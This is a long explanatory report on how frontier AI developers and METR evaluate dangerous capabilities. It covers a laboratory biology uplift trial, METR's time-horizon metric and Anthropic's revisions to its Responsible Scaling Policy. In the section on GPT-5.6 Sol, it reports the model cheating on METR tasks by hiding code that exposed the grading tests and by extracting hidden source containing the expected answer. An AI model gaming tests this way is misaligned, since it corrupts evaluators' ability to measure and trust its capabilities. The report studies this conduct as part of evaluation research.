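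Some of the shortfall may have come from how people used the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although judging whether cells look healthy is partly a visual skill. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues could not separate the effect of weak models from that of weak elicitation, so the trial shows what these novices got out of the models, not the most that anyone could.

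The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make it overstate or understate the threat. The staff supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But an attacker might have helpers, work for much longer than eight weeks, and choose tools more carefully. The trial estimated the average effect on ordinary novices, not the effect on the few unusually able and persistent people who pose the danger.

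### Speed against validity

The models in the trial were out of date by the time the results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task on which the models in their trial had performed poorly.

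| Kind of test | Example | Time participants had | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for the model | Virology Capabilities Test | None needed after experts set the baseline | Whether a novice can use the answers |
| Written plans by people | Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 | Up to two days | All practical work |
| Laboratory work by people | Hong and colleagues' trial | Eight weeks | Getting materials, and joining the steps together |

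No test in the table gives a developer strong evidence about its newest model in the weeks before release. A developer can run a question set on every version of a model, but a high score shows little about how much the model would help someone in practice. Laboratory trials provide much better evidence of this, but the models tested have since been replaced.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to connect the fast tests to the slow ones. Researchers would use past human trials to estimate how uplift U depends on a model's scores on n ordinary benchmarks, B₁ to Bₙ:

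U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each β is how much uplift changes with that benchmark's score. The formula would then predict a new model's uplift from its scores alone, and developers would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying.

The idea is attractive, but biology is a hard field to start with. Researchers need trials of several models of different strength to estimate the βs. The laboratory trial let people switch freely among many models, so it provides roughly one data point, with a wide margin of error. Another problem is that a benchmark's score stops rising once it is saturated, so the formula would predict no further uplift even if the models kept improving.

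Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical advice is easier to adopt. They want trials large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect. They also want developers who claim a model is safe to show that its effect is below a limit set in advance, since finding no significant difference may only mean the trial was small. To the usual two groups they add a third, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

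### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic has treated its leading models of 2026 as having reached the first threshold but not the second. In June it wrote that this was a "much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July. It again put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to the model.

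The verdict on Mythos 5 depends heavily on how Anthropic words the second threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company documents, an earlier version focused on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The revised version requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But if the record is accurate, a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems much closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

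Human trials will be even harder to run for this threshold. World-leading specialists are fewer and busier than students, and nobody can write a marking scheme for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 at this threshold included conversations with a single expert over two days, and questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, which it considered only weak evidence.

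### Precaution or ignorance

On one reading, the decisions of 2025 show the system working as designed. Both companies had committed to act before they were certain, and both did. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. The early tests also gave useful warning. Improvement in one model prompted Anthropic to prepare protections for the next, in time for its release. The protections could be reversed, and Anthropic expected them to affect few legitimate users, which is reasonable if the alternative is a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic.

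On the other reading, the companies added safeguards because the old question sets were saturated and nobody had a better test ready, so the decisions are weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. The laboratory trial included Opus 4, with its safety filters off, and found no clear uplift. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of success, so it doesn't prove the safeguards unnecessary, but nobody has shown that they were needed either.

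The two readings are compatible, but the precautionary one matters more for the first threshold, because a developer can justify a modest, reversible safeguard without proof of danger. The developer also needs to know what evidence would justify removing the safeguard, and a trial that can't distinguish no effect from a doubling won't provide it.

Uncertainty about what a model can do is a much poorer basis for decisions at the second threshold, where the stakes are higher and the necessary protections probably cost more. In 2025, Anthropic acted as though Opus 4 had crossed the first threshold because it could not rule that out. In 2026, it was less sure than before about the second threshold but still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. That judgement may be correct, but it relies more on expert opinion than the decision about Opus 4 did, and the laboratory trial of novices does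 not directly test it.

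## METR's time horizon: a measure that models outgrew

The laboratory trial in biology was too slow to repeat for every new model. METR, whose team had tested GPT-4, wanted a measure it could apply to successive models and plot over several years. It chose the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for a single step. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by the time a skilled human needs.

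### From human hours to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with three sets of tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and a program can mark the results.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Because these people lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

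The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the exam model from the first section, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(a(ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and a is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If a were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

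The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help it only on that last third.

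### A trend to forecast from

A pass-or-fail threshold shows whether a model has reached it, but not how fast models are approaching it. Ordinary benchmarks show this only for a short time, because models soon saturate them, scoring so high that the test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. Scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with solving this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale of human time.

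Such a scale makes forecasting simple. If horizons double every D months, they will grow from h to a higher level H in D × log₂(H/h) months. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months if D is 7 and 16 months if D is 4.

The scale can also show that a forecast was wrong. In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that models might reach a horizon of eight hours by the summer. METR then measured GPT-5 at a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress that year had been somewhat but not dramatically faster than before.

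In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and switched testing software. The first four rows below come from that revision. METR corrected another statistical mistake in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
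| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Estimates of the doubling time vary by more than a factor of two:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
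| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the variation comes from the starting date, because growth has been faster in recent years. The choice of tasks matters too. The revision cut the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which raised the estimated growth rate between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated growth rate for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023.

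Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 revised tasks and found another reason for caution. For AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from models passing through this range, but that can't explain the growth from one hour upwards.

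METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025 and Mythos Preview in May 2026. If both values are roughly right, the horizon doubled four times in 13 months, which would have taken 28 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. A developer that had planned its safeguards around that rate would have lost more than half its preparation time. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the trend might have sped up since 2024, so the measure gave developers a warning, but they could not safely plan around the dates it implied.

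### Too few tasks left to fail

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. By early 2026 it had too few of the second kind. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks, and only about a dozen were reliably beyond it. This is why the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and uses the interval to argue that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

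Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a single faulty task changes the success rate on these by 20 percentage points. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

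Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that models had exhausted the tasks only at the "arbitrary" level of 50% success, and that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, which matters to anyone deciding whether to hand work to a model, but it doesn't help much with ruling out danger. Attackers can retry, so a safety test needs tasks at which the model almost never succeeds, and METR had run out of those.

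### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic scaffold. In its intermediate submissions on one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

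| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules measures what METR wanted to know. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

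METR considered none of the values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but evidence from the trend can't show whether a new model departs from it, which is partly what a developer tests the model to find out.

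### What new tasks cost

METR could restore the measure by adding longer tasks. Suppose it wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people to time every one:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated that this would easily cost more than a million dollars, before the cost of designing the tasks. METR uses only successful attempts, so every failed attempt by a human tester adds to the cost. 32 hours is only one doubling above 16, and each further doubling of task length doubles the human time needed. If horizons double every four months, a suite of the same size would need eight times as much human time after a year, or 25,600 hours.

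Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) had predicted something like this. It argued that safety policies were coming to need more and better tests than existed, and that the gap would widen because more capable models need more tests and more complicated ones. A good suite could take a small research team several months to build. Running the tests was often only about a tenth of the work, so funding test runs alone would not produce new tests. Its example of a flawed suite was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems. Researchers later found many of them unclear or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check by hand the problems that went into a corrected version.

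Apollo thought that enough money, people and time could close the gap. METR's experience suggests that time is the hardest of the three to find. Its January revision raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, yet its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

### A survey of sixteen researchers

Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It had used tests to show that earlier models fell short of its next threshold for AI research, which is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do that job, and they said no.

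The survey had some advantages. People who use a model every day see it lose track of a project or misunderstand what a colleague wants, and the automatic tests rarely cover such failures. On the narrow question of whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, their opinion was probably better evidence than a benchmark the model had almost completely passed.

The survey was still weak evidence for such a decision. The researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They probably knew of many of the same failures, so their 16 answers provide much less information than 16 independent tests would. They judged the model by what they had got out of it in ordinary use, and a determined effort at elicitation might bring out more. The question also set a high bar, since a model can greatly speed up research without completely replacing any one researcher. Above all, a "no"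 doesn't show how far the model is from the threshold, so a developer that replaces a measured trend with a yes-or-no survey loses the advance notice the trend was supposed to give.

### When fixed tests stop ruling anything out

The METR researcher who worked out the cost of new tasks concluded from cases like these that benchmarks are losing their ability to rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers justify releases partly by pointing to benchmarks on which a model still falls short, but models are outgrowing benchmarks faster and faster, while each replacement costs more and takes longer to build. A new test may be obsolete before it is finished. The researcher expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out such capabilities in a leading model by the middle of 2027. Better tests would help only for a time, because models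 will at some point have the dangerous capabilities, and an accurate test will then detect them.

The last step is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone builds tests. The date is less certain because it depends on models improving as quickly at everything as they have at tasks a program can grade. Developers may still find dangerous abilities that depend on skills in which models are improving more slowly.

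The obvious replacement is an uplift study, but METR's trials with software developers have become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it unaided, so the trials probably understate the speedup. Many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. Even a well-run trial can take months, as the laboratory study in biology did.

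Forecasts and expert surveys are faster, but outside forecasters may not know enough about a fast-moving field, and outsiders have good reason to distrust the opinions of a developer's staff. METR has also begun sending researchers into companies. It conducted a study at Anthropic in November 2026, after which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that the company had redacted the most important evidence.

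Unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics, have no answers for a model to memorise, and they can test for abilities beyond what people can already do. But each problem can be used only once, because a published solution may enter the training data of later models. To compare several models, evaluators therefore have to give them all a new batch at the same time. Failure also shows little, because a weak model and a very strong one can both fail at a problem that no mathematician has solved. And proving theorems may be closer to chess than to most of the work that safety planners worry about.

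METR has also tried a different continuous measure, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 per attempt, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The measure counts partial progress and doesn't rely on a fixed set of tasks that models can outgrow. But it covers only one contest so far, and METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

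### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Some critics never accepted that the time horizon measured anything important. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Kwa and colleagues had listed many of the artificial features themselves. No task involves working with other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the marking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

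Companies have since published figures from their own work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents' success rate on real research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

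METR's formula gives a rough horizon from the two October figures. If we take the task lengths to be the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then a is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. This fits a curve to only two points, but the result is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had reported for Mythos Preview months earlier.

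Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches similar figures by a different method. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after correcting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as the people familiar with the project on whom a company bases its estimates. Dividing by the full ten would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. METR had not measured the longer horizons directly, so Naam relied on figures that others had estimated from a general index of AI capability.

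The objection is strongest for forecasts about jobs and about AI research, where somebody has to decide what is worth doing and whether it has been done well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. The objection is much weaker for cyber attacks, whose success is about as easy to check as success on METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June likewise says that agents complete software projects that take experts days or weeks where progress is easy to check, but are much weaker at strategy and stealth.

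*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential. In one of the new tasks, models design evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Such tasks are again hard enough for models to fail, but METR now needs people to judge the results. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

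## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026: thresholds in use

When a test becomes too easy for models, a developer that has promised to act on the results can no longer tell when its promise applies. Anthropic has faced this problem for longer than any other company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, was the first of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times.

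### The promise of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of abilities with the safeguards they called for:

- ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker.
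- ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help.
- ASL-4 was undefined. Anthropic promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean, for example, thousands of deaths directly caused by a model. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would need security that terrorists and criminal groups were unlikely to defeat. Before releasing one, it would have leading experts attack the finished product, probably for dozens of hours per topic, and would go ahead only if they failed to get significant help with a catastrophe.

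Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it couldn't meet these conditions. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model passed a threshold unexpectedly during training, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

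The policy had a safety buffer to give Anthropic time to react. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

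Suppose the tests trigger at an effective compute of C, so that the danger begins at 6C. In the worst case, a model just below C passes and the next test comes just below 4C. That test triggers while the danger is still a factor of 1.5 away.

The time this provides depends on how fast effective compute grows. At ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic later used as an example, growth by a factor F takes 12 × ln F / ln 9 months. The full buffer would then last almost ten months, and the worst case would leave about two. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023, was still building them in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025, so the buffer alone would have been too short. The plan depended on starting early and, if that failed, on the pledge to pause.

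### Looser rules for testing

After a year, Anthropic found that it had not fully followed its rules. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests was three days late. More importantly, some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict it with confidence. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

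Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the fixed buffer. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic replaced the list of specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It decided that the level of autonomy in the original ASL-3 definition didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, and made that level a checkpoint for further study.

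Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in the month Claude Opus 4 was released. It kept the strict rule under which Opus 4 got ASL-3 protections because Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them. But under the new version, those protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Many of these changes are easy to defend individually. A fixed sixfold buffer, for example, is of little use if nobody can measure it. But each revision also left more to the company's judgement, and a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can redefine it as its models get close.

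### Four hopes and a verdict

With version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) named four effects it had hoped the original would have:

1. Inside the company, staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for a launch, and so build them faster.
2. Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or laws.
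3. When a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act too.
4. By the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone.

Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked. It had developed much better filters to block help with weapons in order to meet the ASL-3 standard, at a cost it could bear. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

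The third and fourth had mostly failed. Models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

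### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls the region near a threshold a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models score high on quick tests, but Anthropic cannot make a strong argument from those scores that the risk is either low or high, and the laboratory trial did not settle the question.

An invented example shows how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes the test. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to

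0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If 90% of harmless models pass the evaluation, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 11%. A failure would still rule out the danger, but by then hardly any models fail.

In this position, the decision depends on whether someone has to prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. A developer that must show its model is safe will add safeguards, while a government that wants proof of danger before it imposes costs will do nothing, even if the two agree completely about the test results. Anthropic could require proof of safety from itself, as it did with Opus 4, but not from its rivals.

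### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards moved to the recommendations for the industry.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule** | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Full tests after a fourfold rise or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
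| **Margin below a threshold** | Sixfold | "Sufficiently far", with no fixed size | No fixed size |
| **Safeguards not ready** | Pause training or delay release | Hold back the model, or reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| **Security against hostile states** | Not yet defined | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |

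The two situations are narrow. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress), and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its safeguards match theirs.

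Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are equally advanced, and one competitor is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. Safety planners worry most about this kind of race. Under version 3.0 Anthropic could still choose to pause, and version 3.1 added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to pause in this one.

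The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the second version went much further, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic had still let many people believe the pledge was binding, and some of them trust its promises less as a result.

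Version 3.0 did not weaken existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons, and to make a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better at a similar cost.

### Thresholds that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, redefines two of the most important thresholds.

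In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, a change that ConductAtlas recorded. To meet it, a model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists, rather than just help expert teams. But Anthropic also reduced the harm required, from weapons far worse than COVID-19 to weapons comparable to it or worse, so the threshold now covers some threats that the old wording missed. The next month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet this threshold.

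The threshold for AI research has changed more often. In 2025 the lower of two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress has doubled in speed or Anthropic expects it to, automated research is probably the cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

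Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic specifies that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is no sign of that. But a company could then come to depend heavily on automated research without crossing the threshold. Unless Anthropic forecasts the doubling correctly, it would also learn of it only after the acceleration had begun, which leaves little warning time. The company admits that this threshold has been hard to define in a usable way.

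### What Risk Reports add

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It must describe each threat, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards in place, then estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are as dangerous.

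This is a better basis for a decision than a test score, because the danger depends on safeguards as well as ability. For example, the second report, published in August 2026, disclosed that bioweapon filters had been missing from contractor conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No capability evaluation could have found this gap. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past rating of the risk from known weapons because of it.

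The ratings are hard for outsiders to check. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, which saw some unpublished material, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with it.

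Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had made a similar complaint about earlier reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he objected that models often scored high on biology and cyber tests, yet the companies usually didn't explain why such results showed the models were safe. He also thought the companies put too little effort into elicitation and published too little for outsiders to tell how much the weak elicitation mattered.

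The complaint applies to some tests more than others. Anthropic published numerical criteria for several of its biology tests of Opus 4, so readers could see how close the model came. But the February report's conclusion did go further than its evidence, as he said. Anthropic now accepts part of his argument, that the science of evaluation often can't give decisive answers.

Outside review would help, but version 3.0 requires it only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand a review in other cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi notes that the Trust did not demand one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

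Risk Reports also use the policy's list of threats. Version 2.2 listed cyber attacks as a threat to monitor but set no threshold for them, and version 3.0 removed them from the list. Yet according to ai.rud.is, cyber security was the largest cause of changes in the August report, even though the report gave it no chapter or rating of its own.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

The immaturity of evaluation science explains some of the policy changes well. Anthropic couldn't measure a sixfold buffer in 2024, and in 2026 it couldn't say whether some models had crossed a threshold. A policy that assumed it could would have given false confidence. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the company narrowed its pledge to pause. Under the old rule, an unclear result led to stronger safeguards, so less conclusive tests should have made the company more cautious.

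A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic dropped the promise when it began to constrain the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. It had relied partly on a survey of its staff to rule this out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The timing looks bad, but crossing the threshold would not have required a pause. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had just published a report on much the same subject.

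The higher thresholds would have been much harder to meet, because they required protection against theft by states. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached them. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. The pledge was therefore not constraining Anthropic in February 2026, but the company expected that the pledge would become a constraint and that it would be unable to keep it.

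This supports a third explanation, that measurement was never the main obstacle. Anthropic's central argument for version 3.0 is that if one company stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That argument would be just as strong if a perfect test had shown the company's model to be dangerous. Anthropic could reply that clear evidence might have persuaded governments to restrain everyone, and that this was never properly tested because the results were ambiguous. That is possible, but nothing in the policy's history shows that clear evidence would have persuaded them.

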